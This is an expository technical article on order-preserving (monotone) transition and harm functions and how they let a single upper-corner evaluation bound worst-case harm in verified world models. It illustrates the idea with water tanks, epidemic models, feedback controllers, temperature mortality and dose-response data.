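# Enforcing and verifying order preservation in learned dynamics and harm models

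## Monotone models and the bounds they give on harm

A function is monotone, or order-preserving, if raising its inputs never lowers its output. The total on a shopping bill, for example, is monotone in the prices. A system that changes over time is monotone if a copy that starts with more of everything than another never has less of anything later. *Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Hirsch and Smith, 2006) surveys the mathematics of such systems, which occur in biology, chemistry, physics and economics.

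Monotonicity matters for safety because it makes worst cases easy to find. Working out how much harm an action could do requires a transition function, f, which takes the present state of the world and an action and returns the next state, and a harm function, h, which takes a state and returns a number for how bad it is. Either can be learned from data, typically by training a neural network. A world model is a learned transition function together with whatever turns raw observations into its state. The exact state is rarely available. A gauge, a camera or a summary gives only a range, and in principle every state in the range needs checking. If f and h are both monotone, checking the worst corner of the range is enough.

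This fits the "guaranteed safe AI" approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The transition function is part of the world model, and the harm function, with a limit on how much harm is tolerable, serves as the specification. The verifier proves once that f and h are monotone, then evaluates a corner each time somebody proposes an action. A proof of monotonicity is a certificate if a machine can check it and it covers the whole domain instead of a sample of points.

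However, obtaining a monotone world model takes work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents should learn world models that predict well and can be formally analysed. This is still a research programme, and monotonicity is one candidate for the property that would make the analysis computationally easy.

### Order and boxes

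Take two water tanks side by side with an opening between them and a pump that fills the first. *Multi-Tasking Genetic Algorithm (MTGA) for Fuzzy System Optimization* (2018) describes a laboratory rig of this kind, in which the flows grow with the square root of the water level. Making them proportional to the level keeps the arithmetic easy. Suppose that every minute the pump adds 20 cm of water to tank 1, each tank loses a fifth of its water through an outlet, and three tenths of the difference in level flows from the fuller tank to the emptier one. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the two levels in centimetres, the transition function is

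next x₁ = 0.5 x₁ + 0.3 x₂ + 20

next x₂ = 0.3 x₁ + 0.5 x₂

The sensors are crude. They report only that tank 1 holds between 40 and 60 cm and tank 2 between 20 and 30 cm.

In the componentwise order, x ≤ y when every coordinate of x is at most the same coordinate of y. So (40, 20) ≤ (60, 30). Neither of the states (40, 30) and (60, 20) is ≤ the other, because each has more water in one tank and less in the other. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) calls such pairs incomparable. A box is the set of all states between a lower corner a and an upper corner b. The sensor report is the box from (40, 20) to (60, 30).

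A transition function f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(y) in every coordinate whenever x ≤ y. The tank function is monotone because none of its four coefficients is negative. An order violation is a pair x ≤ y for which some coordinate of f(x) exceeds the same coordinate of f(y), and the size of the violation is the excess. Monotonicity places no constraint on incomparable pairs.

Monotonicity also doesn't imply that levels rise over time. *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Gao and Pajic, 2020) gives the example of a quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. The quantity keeps falling, but the system is monotone because a larger starting value stays larger throughout.

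A function is often monotone in only some of its inputs. Saoud and Arcak distinguish systems that preserve order only in the state from those that also preserve it in the control input (set by the operator), the disturbance (an input nobody chooses), or both. In their simplest example that preserves order in all three, the next state is x + u + d, where x is the current state, u is the control input and d is the disturbance. In their example that preserves order only in the state, the next state is x + ud·sin(ud), so raising u or d can raise or lower the next state.

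The tanks show the same split. More pumping raises both levels sooner or later and never lowers either, so f is monotone in the pump rate. But f is not monotone in the setting of a valve between the tanks. When tank 1 is fuller, opening the valve lowers the level in tank 1 and raises it in tank 2, so however the settings are numbered, a higher setting can lower one of the levels. At any one ordinary setting, f is still monotone in the water levels, which is enough for what follows if the sequence of settings is fixed in advance.

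### The corner argument

Let f and h be monotone, and let x be any state in the box from a to b. Then x ≤ b by the definition of a box. Since f is monotone, f(x) ≤ f(b). Since h is monotone,

h(f(x)) ≤ h(f(b)).

The harm after one step from any state in the box is at most the harm after one step from the upper corner.

The ordering holds for any number of steps, by induction. If after k steps the state that began at x is at or below the state that began at b, applying f to both states with the same action preserves the inequality. Because h is monotone, the harm at each step of the run from b bounds the harm at the same step of the run from x. The run from b also bounds the total harm over the period, since a sum of monotone functions is monotone.

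In the tank example, let harm be the number of centimetres by which the level in tank 2 exceeds a safety line at 30 cm, or zero if it is below the line. The upper corner (60, 30) moves to (59, 33), so harm after one minute is at most 3. The bound is 4.2 after two minutes and 4.92 after three. It never exceeds 7.5, however long the pump runs, because f maps the state (62.5, 37.5) to itself and a run that starts below that state must stay below it.

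If f is also monotone in the unknown disturbances, the upper run uses the highest value of each disturbance and the lower run uses the lowest. *Robust Model Predictive Control Exploiting Monotonicity Properties* (Heinlein, Subramanian and Lucia, 2024) bounds the next state this way, evaluating f once at the lowest state and disturbance and once at the highest. The saving over checking every corner grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The paper's test case, a cascade of chemical reactors, has up to 25 state variables and 20 uncertain quantities, and a box in 45 dimensions has about 35 trillion corners. Moor and Raisch were already using two corners in 2002, according to *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019). *Efficient Reachable Sets on Lie Groups Using Lie Algebra Monotonicity* (2024) describes the method over a longer horizon as simulating two extreme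 trajectories.

Heinlein and colleagues show that the two evaluations give the smallest box that contains every possible next state, though most of that box may be unreachable. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) compares the box with the set of reachable states on a monotone traffic model and finds that the reachable states form a slanted shape that leaves much of the box unused. This matters less for a bound on harm, because the upper corner of the new box is the next state of the original box's upper corner, so some state in the original box attains the bound.

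The slack in the bound comes earlier, from the sensor report. Suppose that the two tanks never hold more than 80 cm between them. Then the corner (60, 30) cannot occur. The worst possible state is (50, 30), which leads to a level of exactly 30 cm in tank 2 and no harm. The corner argument still gives a bound of 3, which is the worst harm over the whole box but more than the tanks can produce. Better sensors would lower the bound, as would splitting the box into smaller ones and discarding those that contain no possible state.

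A single order violation can make the bound false, not just loose. Suppose tank 1 has a float switch that opens a drain whenever the level is above 55 cm and removes 25 cm of water in that minute. From the upper corner (60, 30), the switch trips, and two minutes later tank 2 is at 26.7 cm, which is harmless. From (54, 30), which is lower in the order, the switch does not trip in the first minute, and tank 2 reaches 32.4 cm. The upper corner therefore gives a bound of zero harm, although the harm from (54, 30) is 2.4.

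The switch is a sensible safety device, but it reverses the order because it acts suddenly. An action that depends on the state becomes part of the transition function, and the combined function must also be monotone. Saoud and Arcak prove that it is when f is monotone in state, control and disturbance and the controller is itself monotone. A controller that drains more when there is more water does not meet these conditions, but the combined function can still be monotone. For example, if the drain opened gradually, taking at most half a centimetre for each extra centimetre in tank 1, all the coefficients would remain non-negative.

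### Staying inside the domain

The induction requires f to be monotone at every state where it is applied. If f is known to be monotone only for levels between 0 and 100 cm, the argument no longer holds once a run leaves that range. In *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, Coogan warns that the discrete-time results hold only while the state remains in the domain. With a learned f, this failure can go unnoticed because a neural network returns a number for any input, including inputs far from its training data.

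The clean remedy is a forward-invariant domain, a set of states that the transition function never leaves. For a monotone f on a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, two evaluations settle whether the box is one:

f(l) ≥ l and f(u) ≤ u.

Suppose f is monotone on the box [l, u]. If l ≤ f(l) and f(u) ≤ u, then l ≤ f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) ≤ u for any x in the box, so the next state is in the box too. If either inequality fails, the system leaves the box from the corresponding corner. The test therefore passes exactly when no state in the box leaves it in one step. When several actions are possible, the test must hold for each of them. If f is also monotone in the action, it is enough to check the lowest action at l and the highest at u.

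If both tanks are 100 cm tall and the pump runs at 20 cm a minute, (0, 0) moves to (20, 0) and (100, 100) moves to (100, 80), so the domain just passes. At 30 cm a minute, the upper corner moves to (110, 80). That is 10 cm more water than tank 1 can hold, so the model is no longer meaningful there. A smaller domain that limits tank 2 to 60 cm passes even with the stronger pump, because its upper corner (100, 60) moves to (98, 60).

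If no suitable box passes, a weaker check is enough for a fixed number of steps. It involves running the lower and upper corners of the sensor box forward. As long as both runs stay inside the domain, so does every run that began between them. This check requires both runs, although the bound on harm uses only the upper one.

Meyer, Nazarpour and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Implementation of UFAD Regulation based on Robust Controlled Invariance*, applied a continuous-time version of the two-corner test to a small-scale physical model of a four-room flat, cooled by fans blowing air up from under the floor. They fitted 40 parameters to 57,079 measurements, so their transition function was learned in a modest sense. A controller can keep all four temperatures in a chosen box exactly when no temperature is rising at the upper corner, with the fans at full power and every disturbance at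 its hottest, and none is falling at the lower corner, with the fans off and every disturbance at its coldest. They chose a box that met both conditions, with ceilings between 28 and 30 °C. The theorem applies to the fitted model, and they found that the flat departed from it in places, for example where an open door stirred up the air in the hotter room.

A monotone network can also define an invariant set that is not a box. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) trains a monotone network B to be low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones, then shows that no step carries a state from below a threshold to above it. The method divides the state space into small boxes. In the simplest version of the check, whenever B is below the threshold at a box's lower corner, it must also be below the threshold at the state that follows the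 upper corner. By monotonicity, the result then holds for every state in the box. On a simulated freeway with 1,000 state variables, this took 151,001 simulator queries and about nine minutes, while one rival method would have needed at least on the order of 2 to the power 1,000 samples. However, the method assumes that the simulated system is monotone, which a published proof supports for the freeway model but which usually has not been proved for a freshly trained network.

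### Why a trained network is not monotone by default

The most common building block for a learned f or h is the ReLU (rectified linear unit) network. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies this function. Layers of these units feed one another, and the result is a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. (The tank harm function, max(0, x₂ − 30), is a single unit.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted next state and the recorded one, but this objective does not enforce order. Weights can take either sign, so a piece can have a negative slope, and fitting noisy data can produce one. With tank 2 at 25 cm, the true law takes 50 cm in tank 1 to 52.5 cm and 51 cm to 53 cm. If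 the instruments recorded 52.9 and 52.6 cm, a network that fits both records perfectly has an order violation of 0.3 cm. More data would shrink such errors but would not rule them out between the data points. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective would not rule them out everywhere either, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the penalty acts only on the points or the distribution that the trainer samples.

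The corner argument takes only a few lines, and nearly all of the difficulty is in establishing its premises. Which real systems preserve an order, and when does harm rise with the state? Can a network be monotone by construction, so that no setting of its weights produces a violation, and still fit the data? If it was trained in the ordinary way, can a solver prove that it has no violations, and is that still feasible for a network as large as a learned world model? When the true dynamics are not monotone, how much accuracy do we lose by forcing the model to be monotone, and would it be better to split it into an increasing part and a decreasing part? Every bound above is about the model f, so what does it prove about the real water?

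## Which dynamical systems preserve order

The corner argument needs a transition function that is monotone in the present state. It is not enough for the state to rise over time, or for the next state to rise with the action. In an epidemic of a disease that leaves lasting immunity, the number of people who have recovered never falls, but the standard model of such an epidemic is not monotone. If next x = u − 0.5x, the next state increases with the action u but decreases with the present state x.

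The right way to test whether a learned model preserves order is to run two copies of it from ordered starting states with the same actions. A tester could easily check instead whether the water level rises during a run or when the pump is turned up, but neither check compares different starting levels.

### Tests on the derivatives

Derivatives let us test for monotonicity one state at a time, since comparing every pair of states is impossible. The Jacobian of a transition function f is the table of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the next value of variable i changes as the current value of variable j increases. If f is differentiable and its domain is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then f is monotone exactly when every entry is non-negative at every state. For systems that must also be monotone in their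 inputs, Alavi and colleagues add columns for the inputs.

If an entry of the Jacobian is negative somewhere, a slight increase in the corresponding variable lowers an output, which violates the order. If no entry is negative, no variable falls along the straight line from a state x to a higher state y, so no output falls either. This argument requires the line to stay inside the domain. For example, a function that equals x between 0 and 1 and x − 2 between 2 and 3 has slope 1 wherever it is defined, but it reverses the order of 1 and 2 by sending them to 1 and 0.

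The Jacobian of a linear function is its matrix of coefficients, so we can see that the tanks pass the test by reading their coefficients. A ReLU network has no derivative where its linear pieces meet, but because the network is continuous, checking the slopes of each piece is enough.

Physical laws usually come as differential equations, dx/dt = F(x), which give the rate of change and not the next state. The test is then weaker: only the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of F, the effects of one variable on another, must be non-negative. A fuller tank drains faster, so its effect on its own rate is negative, but this does no damage. DasGupta, Enciso and colleagues, in *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems*, sketch the reason. Take two runs that start in order, x below y. Before the order can break, some coordinate of x has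 to catch up with the same coordinate of y. At that moment the two values are equal, so the variable has the same effect on its own rate in both runs. Every other coordinate of y is at least as high as that of x, and if those coordinates can only raise the rate, the lower run cannot overtake. (A full proof needs more care at the moment of the tie.)

This is the Kamke condition, named after Erich Kamke, who published a paper on systems of differential equations in 1932. *A Robust Stability Condition for Subhomogeneous Cooperative Time-delay Systems* (2013) gives a version without derivatives: Fᵢ(x) ≤ Fᵢ(y) whenever x ≤ y and xᵢ = yᵢ. *Stability Analysis of Monotone Systems via Max-separable Lyapunov Functions* (2016) gives the version with off-diagonal entries and calls systems that satisfy it "cooperative", the usual name. Morris Hirsch developed much of the theory in a series of papers in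 the 1980s, and Hal Smith published a textbook on it in 1995. The name "cooperative" fits populations in which, as Hirsch writes in *Monotone local flows with dense periodic orbits* (2018), an increase in one tends to increase the growth rate of another. Angeli and Sontag, in *Monotone Control Systems*, extended the condition to inputs, whose effects must all be non-negative.

A differential equation in one variable is always monotone if each starting value leads to only one run, because its Jacobian has no off-diagonal entries to check. Two runs on a line would have to meet before one could pass the other, and once they meet they coincide. A discrete map can jump over the meeting point, so the diagonal entries of a transition function's Jacobian must also be nonnegative. This extra requirement causes most of the difficulties later in this section.

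Observed behaviour can sometimes rule out monotonicity, even when a system's equations are unknown. According to Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, a monotone system of differential equations cannot settle into a stable cycle. If it starts at rest and its input never decreases, its output cannot rise and then fall. So a real system that keeps oscillating under constant conditions is not monotone. The rule about cycles does not apply to discrete maps. For example, a map that swaps the contents of two tanks every minute is monotone, but the levels alternate for ever.

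### Flipping the sign of a variable

Suppose two species compete for food. More of either slows the growth of the other, so both off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are negative and the Kamke condition fails. But if we replace x₂ with −x₂, both entries become positive. So the system preserves a different order, in which a state is higher if it has more of species 1 and less of species 2.

In general, give each variable a sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1. Angeli and Sontag show that a system of differential equations is monotone in the flipped order exactly when

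sᵢ sⱼ ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every i ≠ j.

One example is a system in which a substance takes three forms. Let x₁ be the share in the first form and x₂ the share in the third, which leaves 1 − x₁ − x₂ in the middle form. An input u drives material from the first form through the middle to the third. More material in the first form leaves less in the middle to feed the third, and more in the third leaves less to flow back to the first. Both influences are negative, and replacing x₁ with −x₁ makes both positive. Because the input lowers x₁ and raises x₂, it raises both variables after this change.

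The corner argument still works after flipping, because the sensor report is still a box. Its worst corner is now the one with x₁ low and x₂ high. However, harm must also rise in the flipped order, which is a real restriction. If both species are pests, the requirement fails, because harm rises with x₂ while raising x₂ moves the state down in the flipped order.

For a discrete map, the same condition also applies to the diagonal entries. There sᵢ is multiplied by itself, which gives +1 whichever sign was chosen, so a negative diagonal entry rules out every flipped order.

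### The sign-cycle test

If each influence has a fixed sign, never positive at one state and negative at another, there is no need to try all 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs of n variables. The test uses a graph with an arrow from variable j to variable i whenever j affects i, labeled plus or minus according to the sign of the effect. DasGupta and colleagues prove that a system of differential equations is monotone in some flipped order exactly when every closed chain of arrows has an even number of minus signs. A chain may follow an arrow in either direction, and the effects of variables on themselves do not count.

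We can see why by giving one variable a plus and working outwards. Variables joined by a positive arrow get the same sign, and variables joined by a negative arrow get opposite signs. This fails only if two routes give the same variable different signs, in which case they form a closed chain with a negative product. One pass through the arrows therefore either finds an order that the system preserves or proves that flipping signs cannot produce one.

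Because direction does not matter, a system can fail without any feedback. Sontag describes a chemotherapy drug that kills tumour cells but also damages the immune cells that attack the tumour. The drug shrinks the tumour directly but helps it grow by weakening the immune system, so the chain has three minus signs. A higher dose can therefore leave a larger or smaller tumour, depending on which effect is stronger. Sontag also gives a small set of equations with this kind of conflict. Doubling the first variable raises or lowers the last one, depending on which of two rate constants is larger.

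Requiring fixed signs can force a smaller domain. Alavi and colleagues certify networks of coupled oscillators, some laid out like real power grids. One oscillator pulls on another in proportion to the sine of the angle between them. The sign of the influence depends on the slope of that pull, which is proportional to the cosine and is positive only up to 90 degrees. They restrict every angle to between 0 and 45 degrees, where no influence changes sign, and clip the simulated angles to keep them there. Real generators are not clipped when they drift out of step, so monotonicity holds only while their angles stay close together.

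In large real networks with many negative arrows, the closed chains are rarely all positive, but the networks may come close. Sontag reports on a network of yeast genes with 690 nodes and 1,082 arrows, of which 221 are negative. Removing 41 arrows is enough to make every closed chain positive, whereas random networks of the same size and mix of signs need about 137 removals. Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is hard in general, and DasGupta and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for it. Systems whose networks come this close are candidates for splitting into rising and falling parts.

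### Epidemics and predators

According to *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), monotone systems occur in traffic, chemical reactions, epidemics and most networks that move a commodity between compartments. Whether an epidemic is monotone depends on the disease.

In an SIS model (susceptible, infectious, susceptible), people who recover can catch the disease again. Let xᵢ be the infected share of town i, βᵢⱼ the rate at which infected people in town j infect people in town i, and γᵢ the recovery rate. Then

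dxᵢ/dt = (1 − xᵢ) Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xⱼ − γᵢ xᵢ.

The effect of another town j on town i is βᵢⱼ(1 − xᵢ), which is non-negative because a share cannot exceed 1, so the Kamke condition holds for any number of towns and any pattern of travel between them. The domain is also forward-invariant, since a share of 0 cannot fall and a share of 1 leaves nobody to infect. If a survey gives a range for each town, starting every town at the top of its range produces the worst case for every town at all later times.

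In an SIR model (susceptible, infectious, removed), recovery brings immunity. Susceptible people now need a variable of their own, because the infected share no longer determines how many there are. With transmission rate β and recovery rate ν, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI − νI.

Susceptibles raise infections, and infections lower susceptibles. The two arrows form a closed chain with a negative product, so no choice of signs works.

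The failure is large enough to matter. Suppose that each day the new infections are S × I and half of the infectious people recover. At the start, 90% of the population is susceptible, and testing puts the infectious share between 2% and 10%. Starting from 10%, the epidemic peaks at 23% on day 4 and falls to 7% by day 9. Starting from 2%, it reaches 14% on day 9. A hospital that used the upper corner (10%) to plan for day 9 would expect half as many patients as it might get.

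However, some harms still have their worst case at the upper corner. Let R be the number of people who have recovered or died since the start. Dividing the equation for S by dR/dt = νI and solving gives S = S₀e^(−βR/ν), where S₀ and I₀ are the starting values. Substituting this in leaves one equation in one variable:

dR/dt = ν(I₀ + S₀(1 − e^(−βR/ν)) − R).

The right-hand side rises with both S₀ and I₀, so R at any later time does too. If harm is the number of deaths and a fixed share of removals are deaths, then the upper corner gives an upper bound on harm. A particular harm may therefore still be monotone when the sign-cycle test shows that the state as a whole is not.

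Predator-prey models have the same pattern of signs as SIR. More prey feed more predators, and more predators leave fewer prey, so adding prey today can mean fewer prey in a few years. A single negative effect also stops a longer loop from preserving order. In DasGupta and colleagues' model of testosterone, one substance promotes a second, the second promotes a third, and the third suppresses the first.

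### Long time steps

A simulator often turns a differential equation into a transition function with an Euler step, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant for a time τ:

next x = x + τF(x).

Each off-diagonal entry of the new Jacobian is τ times the old one, so it keeps the same sign. Each diagonal entry is 1 + τ ∂Fᵢ/∂xᵢ. If a variable strongly slows its own growth, a long enough step makes this entry negative, and the transition function fails to preserve an order that the differential equation preserves.

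The cooperative Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of populations that help one another, shows how long is too long. Population i grows at rate rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ per head, where aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for the help it gets from the others and aᵢᵢ ≤ 0 for crowding. If no population exceeds a ceiling x̄, the diagonal entry is at least 1 + τ(rᵢ + 2aᵢᵢx̄). Alavi and colleagues derive from this that the step is safe if

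τ ≤ 1 / −(rᵢ + 2aᵢᵢx̄)

for every i whose denominator is positive. The other populations impose no limit.

For two species with r = 0.5 a year, crowding of −0.005, mutual help of 0.001 and a ceiling of 200 animals each, the denominator is 1.5, so the longest safe step is two thirds of a year, or eight months. Over a one-year step with the other species absent, 150 animals become 112.5 and 200 become 100, which reverses their order. Over an eight-month step, 150 become 125 and 200 become about 133, which preserves it. To preserve order, an extra animal at the start of a step must not cause the loss of more than one animal through crowding by the end.

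Wang and colleagues use a variant with two groups that migrate between patches of land. This variant has no crowding, so their limit depends only on the death and migration rates, not on population sizes.

The loss of order comes from Euler's approximation, not from the length of time. If a differential equation is monotone, the exact state after any interval is a monotone function of the current state. A network trained on weekly measurements of such a system is therefore learning a monotone function, apart from noise. If the network is trained instead on output from a simulator whose step is too long, the function it is learning is not monotone, and a monotone model would correct the simulator's error. The same limit on step size applies to the common design in which a network predicts a change and adds it to the current state, because that is an Euler step.

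### What feedback does

The float switch on tank 1 broke the order by acting suddenly. A controller that acts smoothly can break it too, if it reacts strongly enough. The simplest case is next x = x + u, which is monotone in both x and u. Let x be the excess over a target and let the controller remove k times the excess, so u = −kx. Then

next x = (1 − k)x.

This system is monotone for k ≤ 1. At k = 1 the controller removes the excess exactly. At k = 1.5 it overshoots, turning an excess of 2 into −1 and an excess of 4 into −2, so the higher state ends up lower. Flipping the sign of x does not restore monotonicity, because the diagonal entry is still −0.5.

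Acting in discrete steps can break monotonicity here too. In continuous time, dx/dt = −kx is monotone for any k, because the correction shrinks with the excess. If the controller reads the state only every τ and holds its action in between, the condition for monotonicity becomes kτ ≤ 1, so halving τ doubles the largest allowable k.

With several variables, feedback can also break the order through an off-diagonal entry, and looking more often does not always restore it. Suppose the operator of the two tanks cuts the pump by k cm a minute for each extra centimetre in tank 2. The coefficient of x₂ in the equation for tank 1 then falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − k. Up to k = 0.3, the water flowing back through the opening offsets the cut and the tanks stay monotone. At k = 0.4 the coefficient is −0.1, while tank 1 still raises tank 2, so the two influences form a negative cycle. DasGupta and colleagues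 give the general rule that positive feedback preserves monotonicity and negative feedback destroys it. Weak negative feedback can be harmless, though, if the system already has a stronger positive influence from the same variable to the same target, as the tanks do.

A good safety controller reacts strongly to danger, which can conflict with preserving order. Alavi and colleagues avoid this conflict by training controllers that are also monotone, meaning they never lower the system's input as the state rises. Even when higher states are the dangerous ones, this restriction doesn't reduce the achievable safety if the system is monotone in the input and everything above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Under those conditions, holding the input at its lowest value is the safest policy, and a constant policy is monotone. However, the restriction may make the controller much less useful. For example,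 keeping a pump off prevents it from causing a flood but also stops it from moving any water.

We can keep a strong controller if we accept a looser bound. Suppose the excess is between 2 and 4 and k = 1.5, so the action is between −6 and −3. If we treat the action as an unknown in that range, ignoring its dependence on the state, we can combine the highest state with the highest action. The next excess is then at most 4 − 3 = 1. This bound is valid but loose, since the true maximum is −1. Running the controlled system from the upper corner gives −2, which is below the true maximum and so is not a valid upper bound.

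## When harm is a monotone function of the state

The corner argument's second premise is that harm never falls when the state rises. Physical laws often determine whether a transition function preserves order, but whether harm meets this premise depends on what people decide to count and on records of deaths, injuries and losses, which can be misleading.

### Danger zones

For a threshold c, the danger zone is the set of states x with h(x) > c. If h is monotone and x is in the zone, then every state y ≥ x has h(y) ≥ h(x) > c, so y is in the zone too. The zone is therefore upper-closed, meaning that it contains every state above any of its members. Conversely, if the danger zone is upper-closed for every threshold, then h is monotone. Otherwise some pair x ≤ y would have h(x) > h(y), and a threshold of h(y) would put x in the zone and leave y out.

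We can therefore test for monotonicity without numbers by asking whether adding more of something could ever make a dangerous state safe. In the tank example, the answer is no for "tank 2 is above 30 cm". It is also no for "either tank is above 90 cm" and "both tanks are above 50 cm", because unions and intersections of upper-closed sets are upper-closed. But suppose the wall between the tanks cracks when the levels differ by more than 20 cm. The state (50, 20) is then dangerous, and adding 30 cm to tank 2 makes it safe, so the upper corner of a box no longer bounds the harm.

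The direction of the harm matters more than its exact size. Any positively weighted sum of monotone harms is monotone, so an engineer can combine flood damage with pump wear without knowing exactly how to weight them. Subtracting a benefit can break monotonicity, because if tank 2 also supplies a house, a little more water may do more good than harm.

Alavi and colleagues assume an upper-closed danger zone when they certify monotone systems, though they acknowledge that not every danger zone has this form. The assumption suits their examples of drug delivery, where too high a concentration is toxic, and traffic, where too high a density causes congestion. In their freeway test, a state is unsafe if the density in any road section exceeds 40, on a scale that ends at 50. Heat buildup in a battery or transformer is similar. In all of these cases, something accumulates towards a limit, and the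 harm function assigns no harm to having little of it. That last assumption needs checking, because too low a drug concentration leaves the disease untreated, and a harm function that counts only overdoses omits this harm.

### Heat, cold and death

Temperatures that are too high or too low both do harm. Gasparrini, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality risk attributable to high and low ambient temperature*, analysed 74 million deaths in 384 locations across 13 countries. For each location, they estimated the temperature at which mortality is lowest (the optimum) and the extra deaths on colder and hotter days. They attributed 7.29% of all deaths to days colder than the optimum and 0.42% to days hotter than it. A harm function that only rises with temperature would miss about 95% of the deaths attributed to temperature.

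Risk climbs slowly and roughly in a straight line as the weather gets colder than the optimum, but fast and ever more steeply as it gets hotter. Cold causes more deaths mainly because most days are colder than the optimum, which in temperate countries is at about the 80th to 90th percentile of daily temperatures. So for a planner who worries about the worst day rather than the yearly total, heat matters more than you would expect from the 0.42%.

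That planner could restrict the domain to temperatures above the optimum, where harm is monotone. But the optimum varies a lot from place to place. *Increasing mitigation ambition to meet the Paris Agreement’s temperature goal*, a study of American cities, reports an optimum of 15 °C in St. Louis and 34.5 °C in Phoenix. The optimum can also change over time. According to *Temporal change in minimum mortality temperature under changing climate*, some earlier studies found that it had risen over recent decades, and others found that it had stayed about the same or fallen. If harm is monotone on a domain in one city, it may not be monotone on the same domain in another city, or in the same city 20 years later.

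### Dose and response

Toxicologists have long used a corner argument, giving animals high doses of a chemical and expecting the results to reveal any harm that lower doses could do. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* traces this practice to the 16th-century physician Paracelsus and the maxim "the dose makes the poison", and points out that the inference is valid only if the response is monotone.

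Scientists have disputed for more than a decade whether harm from chemicals that interfere with hormones is monotone in dose. An influential 2012 review by Laura Vandenberg and colleagues called a response non-monotone if the slope of the dose-response curve changes sign within the range of doses tested. Zoeller and Vandenberg (2015), in *Assessing dose–response relationships for endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs)*, write that hundreds of studies have reported such curves. One proposed mechanism is that cells exposed to a lot of a hormone reduce their number of receptors for it, so a high dose can have less effect than a moderate one. On the other side, *Toxicology*, a statement of the German Society of Toxicology's position, cites many scientists who hold that these chemicals have safe thresholds and that the usual risk assessment methods are adequate.

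*Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021) summarises and extends a review of the evidence commissioned by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The reviewers collected experiments with at least five dose groups and signs of a non-monotone response, and applied six checks to each data set. These included whether random variation around a flat line or a monotone curve could explain the pattern, whether the pattern depended on a single outlying dose group, and whether the effect in one of the directions was smaller than 5%. Of 179 data sets from live animals, 10 passed all six checks and 36 passed five. In most of the others, a single outlying group probably caused the apparent reversal.

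The 10 out of 179 does not estimate how common non-monotone responses are among chemicals. The reviewers picked data sets that already looked non-monotone, which raises the share, and small experiments can fail the checks even when the reversal is real, which lowers it. More and colleagues conclude that non-monotone responses do occur, particularly in effects that work through receptors. They found the evidence inconsistent for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the most studied case. One experiment found a U-shaped curve for sperm quality, another found an inverted U, and a large American research programme, CLARITY-BPA, found neither. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*, a 2025 reanalysis of that programme's core study, reports remarkably few statistically significant changes among the several hundred outcomes the study measured.

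Many of the reversals also occur in measurements that are not themselves harms. In one mouse experiment that More and colleagues assess, the level of a protein in the testes rose and then fell as the dose increased, while the visible tissue damage only rose. A harm function defined on the damage could therefore be monotone even though one defined on the protein is not.

A rule for selecting evidence can make harm monotone by definition. *Evaluating adverse effects of environmental agents in food* criticises the US Food and Drug Administration for requiring that an effect increase with dose before counting it as evidence of a hazard. Under that rule, no experiment could show that harm is non-monotone. A modeller who drops training examples because they violate the expected order makes the same mistake.

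Vitamins and minerals are an undisputed example of U-shaped harm, since too little causes deficiency and too much is toxic. More and colleagues describe deficiency and toxicity as two overlapping biological processes, and regulators set an acceptable range with a lower and an upper limit. Harm from deficiency is monotone in the shortfall, and harm from toxicity is monotone in the excess. This suggests that a U-shaped harm can be made monotone by treating shortfall and excess as separate variables.

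### Recoding the state and what it costs

Two variables, degrees too hot and degrees too cold, can replace the temperature. Both are zero at the optimum, and exactly one is positive at any other temperature. Harm rises with each, so it is a monotone function of the two variables.

However, the dynamics may stop being monotone in the new variables. Suppose the weather warms by 3 degrees. This transition is monotone in temperature, because the warmer of two days stays warmer. In the new variables, a state that is 1 degree too cold becomes 2 degrees too hot. A state that is 2 degrees too cold is higher in the new order, but it becomes only 1 degree too hot. This order violation of 1 degree arises because the next value of "too hot" is max(0, hot − cold + 3), in which cold has a negative coefficient.

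The violation makes the bound false. If a sensor reports that the temperature is between the optimum and 2 degrees too cold, the upper corner is 2 degrees too cold, and the bound after the 3 degrees of warming is 1 degree too hot. But if the true temperature was the optimum, it ends up 3 degrees too hot.

A better code would not help, because being 1 degree too cold is less harmful now than being 2 degrees too cold, but more harmful after the warming. Any order that ranks these two states does not match their order by harm at one of the two times. The states therefore have to be incomparable, so neither can serve as the worst case for the other.

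Recoding works if the dynamics never carry a state across the optimum. For example, if a thermostat halves the distance to the optimum every hour, a room that is 4 degrees too cold becomes 2 degrees too cold, and one that is 2 degrees too cold becomes 1 degree too cold, so their order is preserved. The modeller still has to know the optimum, because the new variables are defined by it. If the modeller used Phoenix's optimum for St. Louis, a 30 °C day in St. Louis would count as 4.5 degrees too cold instead of 15 degrees too hot.

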